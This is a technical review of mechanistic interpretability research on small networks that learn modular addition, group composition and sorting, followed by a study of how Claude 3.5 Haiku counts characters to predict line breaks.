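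The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also easy to adjust to fit different results. Networks trained with modulus 66 preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which the researchers take as strong evidence for their account. Across 100,000 networks trained with modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, they found no such preference, and they take this as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Because the account fits both outcomes, it gains little support from either. The shared logarithmic growth is also weak evidence, because the exact theorem needs few parts for a different reason than the networks need few frequencies. A number has few prime factors, while random waves rarely peak together at a wrong answer.

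In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they create variants of each by altering components that don't affect the behaviour being studied. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of the network it came from than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear transformation can convert each into the other. The score is near 1 if this comparison can't identify which network the variants came from, and near 0 if it always can.

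To calibrate the test, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They built 100 transformers for each procedure. Pairs of networks using the same procedure scored high, pairs using different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. The test also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of working out which of two people receives an object. Earlier studies had found different circuits for this task in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

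Sun and Toneva did not include modular addition in their main experiments, so it's unclear how clock and pizza networks would score on their test. The test would probably distinguish a disc from a torus, because a linear transformation can flatten a torus into a disc but cannot turn the disc back into a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the same relationship to argue that the two shapes belong to one family. The two groups can reach different conclusions because they compare networks at different levels of detail, and Sun and Toneva explicitly define equivalence relative to the chosen level.

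The unification is therefore mostly a coarser description, but it rests on two discoveries. First-layer neurons have the same form across several architectures, and the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with the modulus. At the coarser level, the networks share an algorithm, which is to add up waves that all peak at the right answer. The original study already described this as the last step of the clock algorithm. The networks still differ in how they combine a and b, and those differences have practical consequences. Removing frequencies from a pizza network should make it fail first on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on the remaining circles, while a pure clock should show no such weakness.

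## Group composition and rival explanations of the same network

Clock and pizza networks differ in one step of an otherwise similar procedure. Researchers disagreed more deeply about networks trained on a related task, combining permutations. They trained networks of the same design on the same problem but proposed different algorithms, each backed by experiments.

### Permutations of three letters

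A permutation rearranges a list. Applying one permutation after another always gives another permutation. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, the same result as moving the first letter to the end. The order matters, because swapping the last two letters first gives CAB. The networks receive two permutations as arbitrary tokens and have to output their combination. Below, xy means applying y first and then x.

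The six permutations of three letters form a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, must change nothing, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and (xy)z must equal x(yz). The numbers modulo p also form a group under addition.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the two permutations of ABC that leave the last letter in place, "change nothing" and "swap the first two", form a subgroup. Combining one element with every member of a subgroup gives a coset. If we apply each of these two permutations and then swap the outer letters, we get CBA and CAB, the two arrangements with C in front. If we swap the outer letters first, we get CBA and BCA, the two with A at the end. So a coset can describe either where a letter goes or which letter arrives at a place.

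A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each group element x so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y), meaning that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. If the three places are the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.

| Result | Permutation | Movement of the triangle | Trace | Letters left in place |
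|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Change nothing | None | 2 | 3 |
| BAC | Swap the first two | Reflection | 0 | 1 |
| ACB | Swap the last two | Reflection | 0 | 1 |
| CBA | Swap the outer two | Reflection | 0 | 1 |
| CAB | Move the last to the front | Rotation by 120° | −1 | 0 |
| BCA | Move the first to the end | Rotation by 240° | −1 | 0 |

A simpler representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller ones.

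### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks combine elements of any finite group in three steps. The embeddings convert x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y). The neurons multiply these to get ρ(xy). The output weights then score each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), which is largest when z = xy, because the matrix is then the identity. For permutations of three letters, represented by 2×2 matrices, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong ones score 0 or −1. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w_k(a+b−c).

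The researchers' main network combined two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which gives 14,400 possible input pairs. The network had a single layer of 128 neurons, no attention and a separate embedding for each of the two inputs. Its weights used only two representations, the sign and the standard representation, which is the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the network's loss fell by 70% when the researchers kept only that part.

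Removing the directions for ρ(xy) in the standard representation from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from guessing. Removing the directions for ρ(x) and ρ(y) had no effect.

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, including modular addition, the symmetries of polygons and permutations of six objects, using both simple networks and transformers. On average, the representations each network had learned explained at least 93% of the variance in its embeddings. In the ablations, keeping only the predicted terms lowered the loss for permutations of five objects but raised it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.26 in transformers that added modulo 118. The learned representations also varied between random seeds, so the researchers concluded that networks learn circuits from the same family but not always the same circuits.

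This account is weakest in explaining the multiplication. In the main network, ρ(xy) explained only 11% of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation, and the researchers worked out how neurons multiply only for one-dimensional representations. Their ablation shows that the network needs information about the product in this form, but the neurons might not compute it by multiplying matrices.

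### Ruling out positions

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the setup with 128 networks for permutations of five objects and 100 for permutations of six. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign. Instead, they noticed that each permutation's contribution to a neuron takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

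A simplified neuron for three letters shows how this could work. Suppose the neuron checks whether C ends up in front. The permutation y is applied first and contributes −1, 0 or 1 if it sends C to the first, second or third place. The permutation x is applied next and contributes 1, 0 or −1 if it fills the front from the first, second or third place. The contributions cancel exactly when x takes the front letter from the place where y put C, so any other total means that C is not in front. The neuron is active only when the total is positive, and it then raises the logits of answers with a different letter in front. A second neuron with the signs reversed can cover the negative totals. Enough neurons of this kind, for different letters and places, leave only one possible answer.

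The researchers looked for such neurons by comparing each neuron with every subgroup, of which there are 156 for five objects. For more than 99.2% of neurons, the contributions varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of these neurons they barely varied within a coset. Removing the exceptions left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects and reduced it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

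Stander and colleagues also explained why the logits had looked like traces. They proved that the number of cosets shared by the right answer and a candidate correlates with the trace. In the simplest case, the table of permutations above, each trace is one less than the number of letters left in place. The trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹) is therefore one less than the number of letters that xy and z put in the same place. A network that only counts matching places would rank answers the same way as one that multiplies matrices, so the fit to the logits could not distinguish the two explanations.

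### The same interventions on a different network

Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by intervening on the networks. If neurons rely on cancellation, reversing the sign of one input should ruin the answers, but reversing both signs should not. Replacing ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then detect negative totals too. The results matched these and their other predictions.

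In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so the networks could at most use approximate cosets, not the exact ones the explanation requires.

| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
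|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The pattern is the same, so these interventions provide little evidence for exact cosets. Stander and colleagues considered the absolute-value result especially hard to explain with matrix multiplication, because replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. But ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2. If the t/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, switching to the absolute value doubles what the neurons contribute to the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that already answers correctly.

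### One formula for all the neurons

Wu and colleagues trained another 100 networks on permutations of five objects. They confirmed what both earlier studies had reported about individual neurons but found that neither explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how ReLU could multiply matrices. The coset explanation doesn't specify which values each neuron should use or how strongly it should affect each answer.

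In the new account, the network has a vector for each place. For three letters, these vectors point to the corners of the triangle, and for five objects there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The matrices of the representation only exchange these vectors with one another. There is at least one neuron for every pair of a starting place b′ and a final place b, and up to scaling the logit of answer z is

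f(z | x, y) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The vector a is the same for every neuron. Its dot products with the place vectors determine the values that the neurons use, such as the 1, 0 and −1 in the example above.

Three letters require nine neurons. Take y as "swap the first two" and x as "swap the last two", so that the right answer is BCA. Only three neurons are active, and each lowers the logits of the answers it rules out and raises the others by half as much:

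| Neuron and activation | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is not first": 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "C is not first": 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| "C is not last": 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Each neuron looks like a narrow rule about one letter and one place, yet a single formula generates all nine. Studies of arithmetic neurons in language models could not distinguish separate narrow rules from rules generated by one formula. If the neurons follow the formula exactly, the logit of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the correct answer has the highest logit by the same margin for every pair of inputs. If each neuron had its own vector a, the neurons might still detect cosets, but an equal margin would no longer be guaranteed.

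The formula also explains why networks in the first study, across 50 seeds, learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues calculate that the standard representation needs at least 5 vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

### Compact proofs

To test the explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a compact proof, a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy that takes less computation than trying every input. The proof has four steps:

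1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealized network.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate the most by which the real network's logits could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

In the three-letter example, the right answer scores 1.5 higher than any other. If the real network's deviations can reduce this margin by at most 1 for some pair of inputs, it must get that pair right. A wrong explanation can make the possible deviations so large that the bound is useless, but it cannot produce a false guarantee.

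Trying every input takes time proportional to m|G|³, where m is the number of neurons and |G| is the number of elements in the group. The proof takes time proportional to m|G|², partly because the formula's symmetry means that one run of the idealized network gives the margin for all inputs. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

The coset explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The new formula guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but its bound was 0% for about half of them, even though the networks answered essentially every input correctly. Many of the networks with poor bounds did not follow the formula. In some, the vector a varied between neurons, and in others certain pairs of places had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither defect had an average bound of 91.7%. That average somewhat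 overstates how well the formula works, because the researchers identified the defects by looking at networks with poor bounds.

A bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the bound also depends on how the explanation is translated into an idealized network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions for the coset version may have been too pessimistic. A high bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, since a badly wrong description of the weights would be unlikely to produce one.

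All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier studies reported, with each neuron using a single representation and responding to cosets. But in many networks the neurons did not fit together as the formula requires, so a network can have these properties without following the formula. Such networks are not necessarily patchworks. Networks in which *a* varied had higher loss and larger weights, but their versions of *a* still lay in a single plane, so there may be a simpler description that nobody has found.

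### How training selects a representation

All three explanations start from the observation that each neuron specialises in one representation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in a simplified network for every finite group. With probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron keeps a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate) and loses the rest. The neuron's coefficients for that representation form matrices of rank one, each a column multiplied by a row. The researchers present this rank-one structure as new, but Wu and colleagues had already observed it in trained networks, and terms such as b · ρ(x)a have the same form.

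The proof treats training as a competition between representations. A neuron has one set of coefficients for each input and one for the output, and each set grows at a rate that depends on the product of the other two. Since the total size of the weights is fixed, a representation that grows faster displaces the others. For commutative groups, in which order does not matter, He and colleagues show that the representation with the largest initial coefficients wins, provided that the phases are already aligned and the input and output coefficients start at the same size. For other groups, neurons in their experiments more often ended up with higher-dimensional representations, which receive a larger share of the random starting weights.

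The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The neurons square their inputs instead of using ReLU.
- The network trains on every possible pair, so the theorem says nothing about generalization to unseen pairs or grokking.
- Training moves in infinitely small steps, first adjusting only the direction of the weights and later only their scale.
- The logits start close to zero, which allows a simpler approximate loss. The theorem describes the end of training on this loss, but its path provably stays close to the real one only for a limited time.

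He and colleagues prove perfect accuracy only for certain commutative groups, such as addition modulo an odd number, and rely on experiments for the rest.

The theorem also cannot explain how the neurons come to share a common vector a. The approximate loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each neuron, so the neurons train independently and nothing pushes them toward the same a. The advantage of higher dimensions also does not match the earlier networks, since none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned the six-dimensional representation. Those networks had only 128 neurons and were trained with weight decay, either of which could favour representations that need fewer neurons.

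### Testing a claim against its rivals

None of the three explanations describes the network as a set of unrelated rules, so the dispute does not support the patchwork view. It shows that researchers can have good evidence for a compact algorithm and still be wrong about which one. Their tests mostly established which information the network uses and in what form, but several operations could produce or use that information. The claim that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm has the same weakness.

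An intervention supports a proposed algorithm only if the most plausible rival explanations predict a different result. One safeguard that takes little work is to repeat the test on a network that cannot be using the algorithm, as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53. Another is to replace the whole mechanism with the proposed formula in many networks. A researcher who had analysed only one of Wu and colleagues' 100 networks could easily have picked one that follows the formula and assumed that the rest did too.

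Compact proofs are a stricter test, but they are far from practical for language models. Even the reduced-compute calculation for permutations has to cover every pair of inputs to limit the possible deviations, and a language model has too many possible inputs for that. Researchers who claim to have found a compact algorithm in a large model therefore have to rely on samples of inputs and on interventions. In a network with 128 neurons, these kinds of evidence were not enough to decide between the matrix and coset explanations.

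## Sorting, list programs and generalization to longer inputs

Researchers dispute both which procedure a network uses and whether that procedure is general or only fits the kind of inputs seen in training. Modular addition is a poor test of generality because it has a fixed, finite set of inputs. Sorting is a better test because researchers can train a network on lists of 16 numbers and then give it lists of 30 or 200. Correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training is called length generalization. Of the two ways to add described earlier, only carrying generalizes to longer inputs.

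### Sorting with one attention head

In the usual version of the task, a network reads an unsorted list and a separator, then writes the sorted list one number at a time. A single attention head can do this with one rule, which is to attend from the current number to the smallest larger number in the list and copy it to the output. The head's attention scores must be very low for numbers up to and including the current one, peak just above it, and then fall as the numbers get larger.

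Take the list 31, 8, 47, 12, 26. In this illustration, the score falls by 0.5 for each step above the current number, and the separator counts as zero. The softmax gives these attention weights:

| Current token | 8 | 12 | 26 | 31 | 47 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 26 |
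| 26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 31 |
| 31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 47 |

In this head, two candidates' scores differ by the slope of the scores times the distance between the candidates. After 12, the candidates 26 and 31 are five apart, so their scores differ by 2.5 and 26 gets about twelve times as much weight. If the list contained a long run of consecutive numbers from 13 upwards, 13 would get only 39% of the weight, and a small error in the scores could put 14 ahead of it. The head applies the same rule to every list, but the scores must be more precise when the numbers are close together.

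### How the sorting head develops

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP to sort lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. At first, both heads learned to copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, the ranges no longer overlapped, so only one head copied each number.

The network's estimated complexity fell as the heads divided the work. The researchers estimated complexity with the local learning coefficient, which reflects how much the weights can change without raising the loss. A solution that allows more change counts as simpler. Complexity also fell without weight decay, although the heads then divided the work less cleanly.

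The result depended on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists, which averaged 4.7 in ordinary random lists. When the researchers trained on lists with smaller gaps, the ranges became shorter and the scores within them steeper. Across many datasets, steepness multiplied by average gap stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training made the scores only as precise as the data required.

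The same was true of large gaps. In the network trained on ordinary lists, certain large gaps made up less than 1% of the training cases, and the loss on them was 0.30–0.62, compared with 0.02–0.04 on common gaps. For some large gaps, the scores even increased with distance on average, so the head tended to favour the wrong number. The rule was therefore reliable only on the kinds of input that training had covered.

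With an average gap of 2.2, one head eventually copied every number, while the other slightly adjusted the first head's output and had no effect on accuracy. This solution was considerably simpler by the researchers' measure, but the loss on ordinary lists rose as the heads moved towards it and the complexity fell.

### Two solutions with perfect training accuracy

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two layers, one more than sorting requires. Each layer had one attention head, and the networks had no information about the positions of tokens. Each training list had 16 different integers, from 1 to 256 in most experiments. Each of the 60,000 training steps used 4,096 new lists, about 246 million in total, so lists almost never repeated.

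The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and all of them sorted lists of 16 items perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every list, while the others sorted almost none. The researchers call the first group single-stage and the second group two-stage. Removing the first attention layer badly impaired sorting in every network.

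On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, even when the list contained every number in the vocabulary. The single-stage networks failed.

The reason appears to be that numbers in longer lists are closer together. For K different numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap is (N+1)/(K+1). With N = 256, this is 15.1 for lists of 16 but only 2.0 for lists of 128, and a list of all 256 numbers has no gap larger than 1. To separate the effect of small gaps from that of length, Gatmiry and colleagues tested short lists of consecutive integers in random order. The single-stage networks failed on these too, but the two-stage networks sorted them.

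In another test, networks trained on lists of 32 numbers received 32 consecutive integers. The chance of a random training list containing those integers was about 10⁻³⁹. The two-stage networks got every number right, while the single-stage networks got 89% right. If the single-stage networks' errors were spread evenly, few of their lists would be entirely correct.

### Division of labour by gap size

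In single-stage networks, the attention head gives appreciable weight to 3.6 numbers on average at the training length. The output is correct even when the right number doesn't get the most weight. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the MLPs pick the right number from the blend. At eight times the training length, the blend averages 8.7 numbers, which presumably makes the right one much harder to pick out.

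In two-stage networks, the attention layers specialise by the size of the gap between one number and the next. When the next number is only one higher, most of these networks still predict it correctly without the second layer, but they need that layer when the gap is large. The researchers confirmed this by redirecting each layer's attention to a different number and checking whether the output changed to match. By a gap of 20, the first layer's direct influence on the output had almost disappeared, while redirecting the second layer still changed the output to match nearly every time.

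The first layer also seems to help the second at intermediate gaps by setting an upper limit on its search. In a test where the current number was 250, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer then usually attended most to a number between 250 and the forced target, and that number rose with the target until it levelled off at about 300. At typical gaps, the second layer attended most to the right number 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

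This specialisation is imperfect in some two-stage networks, where the first layer alone cannot reliably handle even a gap of 1. In one analysis, its accuracy at that gap was near chance for small numbers and close to 100% for numbers above about 250. This looks more like a rule for part of the number line than a general method for small gaps.

Two-stage networks typically handled larger gaps than single-stage ones, but every network the researchers tested failed abruptly once a single gap became large enough. Both solutions are therefore approximations of one general rule that break down at different points, and strictly speaking neither is a compact algorithm.

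### Small changes in the set-up

Small differences in the starting weights determine which solution a network learns. With equally large starting weights in both layers, 26 of 100 networks were two-stage. All were two-stage when Gatmiry and colleagues made the second layer's weights 30% larger, and none were when they made the first layer's weights 20% larger. As with clock and pizza, the task and the data did not determine the solution, and here the solution affected whether the network could handle longer lists.

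The link between a second attention layer and generalization also depends on the architecture and on the length of the training lists. With two heads per layer, every network handled longer lists, including single-stage networks and networks with only one layer. Even single-stage networks sorted consecutive integers perfectly when trained on lists of length 64, but not even two-stage networks generalized perfectly when trained on lists shorter than 16.

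### Whether the simpler solution generalizes better

Many researchers expect training to favour simple solutions, and simple solutions to generalize better. If simplicity means using fewer layers, the sorting networks are a counterexample.

A closely related task gave the opposite result. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest of 16 integers from 1 to 4,096, with repeats allowed. Here the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in short lists and common in long ones. Single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. If the minimum has attention score a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score a₂, the minimum gets more than half of their combined weight only if

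a₁ − a₂ > ln n.

With 20 copies, the scores must differ by more than 3. The researchers suggest that the second layer helps with such distinctions but did not establish this. A third task was to pay an amount by repeatedly choosing the largest coin that fits. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better on this task, though the pattern was weaker.

Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone does not predict how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Every solution fails on some inputs, and its performance depends on whether those inputs become more common. This explains both results better than a general preference for simple or complex solutions.

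However, the number of layers is a crude measure of simplicity. A single-stage network may have the longer description, since its MLPs have to recover the right number from many different blends, and the researchers did not measure description length. This objection doesn't apply to Urdshals and Urdshals, who measured complexity from the loss and also found a simpler solution that did worse on unfamiliar lists. The studies are good evidence that a simpler network need not be more general, but they don't show that a short and exact algorithm would generalize badly.

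### Translating networks into programs

If a network contains a short general procedure, a researcher should be able to write it down as a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) introduces a largely automatic method for doing this. RASP is a programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer. A "select" instruction determines which positions to attend to, "aggregate" averages the values at those positions, and element-wise operations correspond to the MLPs. According to an earlier conjecture, a transformer trained on short inputs will generalize to longer ones if the task has a short RASP program that works at every length.

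The method has two steps:

1. Rewrite the network as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the attention heads. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the network's normalisation between layers.
2. Remove every line that has little effect on the output, and replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations where possible, such as "attend to positions where the key equals the query".

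The translation counts as successful if the program matches the network's answer at every scored position on at least 90% of test inputs. Huang and colleagues trained small networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested the programs on inputs of up to 150.

The second step can make a program much shorter. Two networks learned to find the most frequent character in a string. The first step turned one into a program of 56 lines and the other, which had four layers, into one of 16,201,616 lines. The second step reduced both to the same three-line program, which computes each character's share of the string and uses these shares as the logits.

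The sorting program applies the attention rule described earlier, then an element-wise operation that converts the resulting blend into the number with the most weight in it. When no larger number is left, the attention spreads out, and the same operation produces the end marker. For copying a list without repeated tokens, the method recovered the two-step circuit that continues repeated sequences. For checking nested brackets, it found a program that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets.

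For each task, the researchers applied the method to the network that generalized best. Each formal language in the table is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as "no three zeros in a row".

| Tasks | Networks that generalized | Translated | Networks that did not generalize | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues also trained ten sorting networks with one layer and one head. All ten had short programs and generalized to longer lists, whereas Gatmiry and colleagues found that such networks fail on longer lists. Crowding is again the most likely explanation. Huang and colleagues trained on lists of up to 50 numbers from a vocabulary of 150, where the average gap can be as small as 3, so their training lists included many more close numbers. The studies also differ in other ways, including how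 the networks represent positions. One of Huang and colleagues' networks sorted every longer test list correctly but only 97.8% of lists within the training range, perhaps because short lists contain large gaps.

### What a failed translation shows

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on networks that don't generalize to the networks themselves, which may rely on heuristics that no short program can describe. Their tests only partly support this explanation.

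A program has to match the network's mistakes too. If a network used a short procedure up to length 50 and behaved erratically beyond that, no short program would match it at all lengths. The researchers therefore took six networks that were almost perfect on the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and tried to match them on the training lengths alone. They could now translate three of the networks into programs, but not the others. For the three they could now translate, the earlier failure did not show that the network used a patchwork of heuristics on the training lengths.

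The method also failed on five networks that generalized perfectly to longer strings, because it could not replace their normalisation with a linear operation. One of these networks checked brackets nested up to three deep. The method succeeded on the networks for depths of two, four and twelve, so it seems unlikely that only the depth-three network lacked a short procedure. Partly trained networks provide similar evidence. One version of a copying network scored 99.9% on the training lengths and 81% on the longest inputs, but the method could not translate it, although it could translate the finished network.

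Some evidence suggests that normalisation is not the whole problem. When the researchers left it in place and only removed connections, most of the untranslatable networks still needed a large share of their connections. But showing that these networks are patchworks of heuristics would take knock-out tests of individual rules, as in the arithmetic and Othello studies, because dense connections alone are not enough evidence.

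A successful translation is therefore much better evidence than a failed one. It yields a specific procedure that works across many lengths, although the 90% criterion allows exceptions on up to a tenth of the inputs. A network can also be translatable without generalizing. Of ten networks trained to find the most frequent bit in each of three interleaved sequences, two could be translated, although none generalized.

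### Learning to swap neighbours

The sorting networks above learned from correct answers. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task*, instead used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards. Their 475 small transformers sorted lists of six or eight numbers by swapping neighbouring numbers, as in the bubble sort algorithm. The reward was 1 for the move that completed the sort and −0.001 for any other move.

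The researchers propose that the networks learned a two-step procedure. First, attention assigns each position a value that increases with the number there. The network then swaps the neighbours whose values differ most. In the list 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, the largest drop is from 6 to 1, so the network should swap those two.

This description is only approximate. In networks with nearly perfect accuracy, the chosen swap had the largest difference in 76–77% of cases and was among the top two in more than 92%. In sufficiently wide networks trained on lists of six, the attention values put 87% of pairs in the right order, which leaves about two of the 15 pairs reversed. A network that relied only on these values should make more mistakes than these networks did, so something else must contribute to the choice. The researchers did not intervene on the attention values, so the evidence that these values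 cause the swaps is correlational.

Wider networks followed the proposed procedure more closely, even after extra width stopped improving accuracy. But in Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, extra width favoured the single-stage solution that failed on longer lists. Bhalla and colleagues did not test their networks on longer lists, so an orderly internal ranking of six or eight numbers may not be a general sorting procedure.

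## Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest compact algorithms so far come from small networks trained on a single artificial task. Commercial language models are much larger and learn from ordinary text, so they may not contain anything similar. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, looked for a compact mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model decides where to end a line, which it had learned to do from its training text.

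Source code, emails, court rulings and scanned articles often have a maximum line width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to determine when the line is full, but its input doesn't include how many characters each token contains. The researchers inserted line breaks into ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

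### Eight characters left

In the researchers' main example, the line limit is 50 characters. The two previous lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine characters including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the text mentions atomic number 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

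The computation has four parts:

1. Count the characters in the current line (42).
2. Estimate the maximum width from the earlier lines (about 50).
3. Compare the two to find how many characters remain (about 8).
4. Compare this with the length of the likely next word, and end the line if the word is too long (9 is more than 8).

The first line stopped at 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the line width could be anything from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum" would fit even with a full stop after it. Haiku gives the line break a probability of 0.79.

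### The character count as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues started with a set of ten million features, similar to those in the earlier study of how Haiku adds. Ten of these features track the character position in the line. Each is active over a range of character counts, and the ranges overlap and are wider at higher counts. On the word "called", for example, features for roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters are active. Described this way, the mechanism seems to be a patchwork of ten narrow detectors.

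The researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, from 1 to 150, and found a simpler description. Six directions capture 95% of the variance among these 150 averages. The averages lie in order along a twisting curve, similar to the helix for numbers. This curve is a feature manifold, which is a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies continuously. The ten features correspond to points on the curve, and combinations of two or three neighbouring features give the positions in between.

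The ten features and the curve are therefore two descriptions of the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra complexity of describing a mechanism in more pieces than necessary. A method that splits activations into many small features can make a single mechanism look like a patchwork. However, the researchers had to find the curve by hand. Their first attempts, which used only probes and patching, failed because the team didn't yet know which quantities to look for.

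There is good evidence that Haiku uses this curve. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, although it could also do so if the counts lay along a straight line. When the researchers removed the curve's main directions at one early layer, the loss rose considerably where the next token was a line break and barely changed elsewhere. They also altered the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for a different count. Doing this in only the six directions was enough to change whether the model ended the line.

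### Why a curve works better than a line

A straight line would be the simplest way to store a count, but the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1 to keep neighbouring counts equally far apart. The model also normalises its vectors between layers, which removes much of the difference in length.

The other disadvantage is that no attention head could pick out the width closest to a count. Attention scores are dot products, so if a count i and a width k both lie on straight lines, their score is proportional to i × k. A count of 42 would then match a width of 100 better than a width of 50.

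At the other extreme, each count could have its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The counts would be easy to tell apart, but they would take up 150 dimensions. Small errors would also be serious, since 43 would be as different from 42 as 142 is.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. All its points can have about the same length, nearby counts have similar vectors, and distant counts have dissimilar ones. But in so few dimensions, distant counts can't all be at right angles to one another, so the curve ripples. This is easiest to see on a circle. Suppose each point has five coordinates, a constant and the cosine and sine at two frequencies, all with equal weight. Two points separated by the angle θ then have the similarity

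(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

| Angle between the points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

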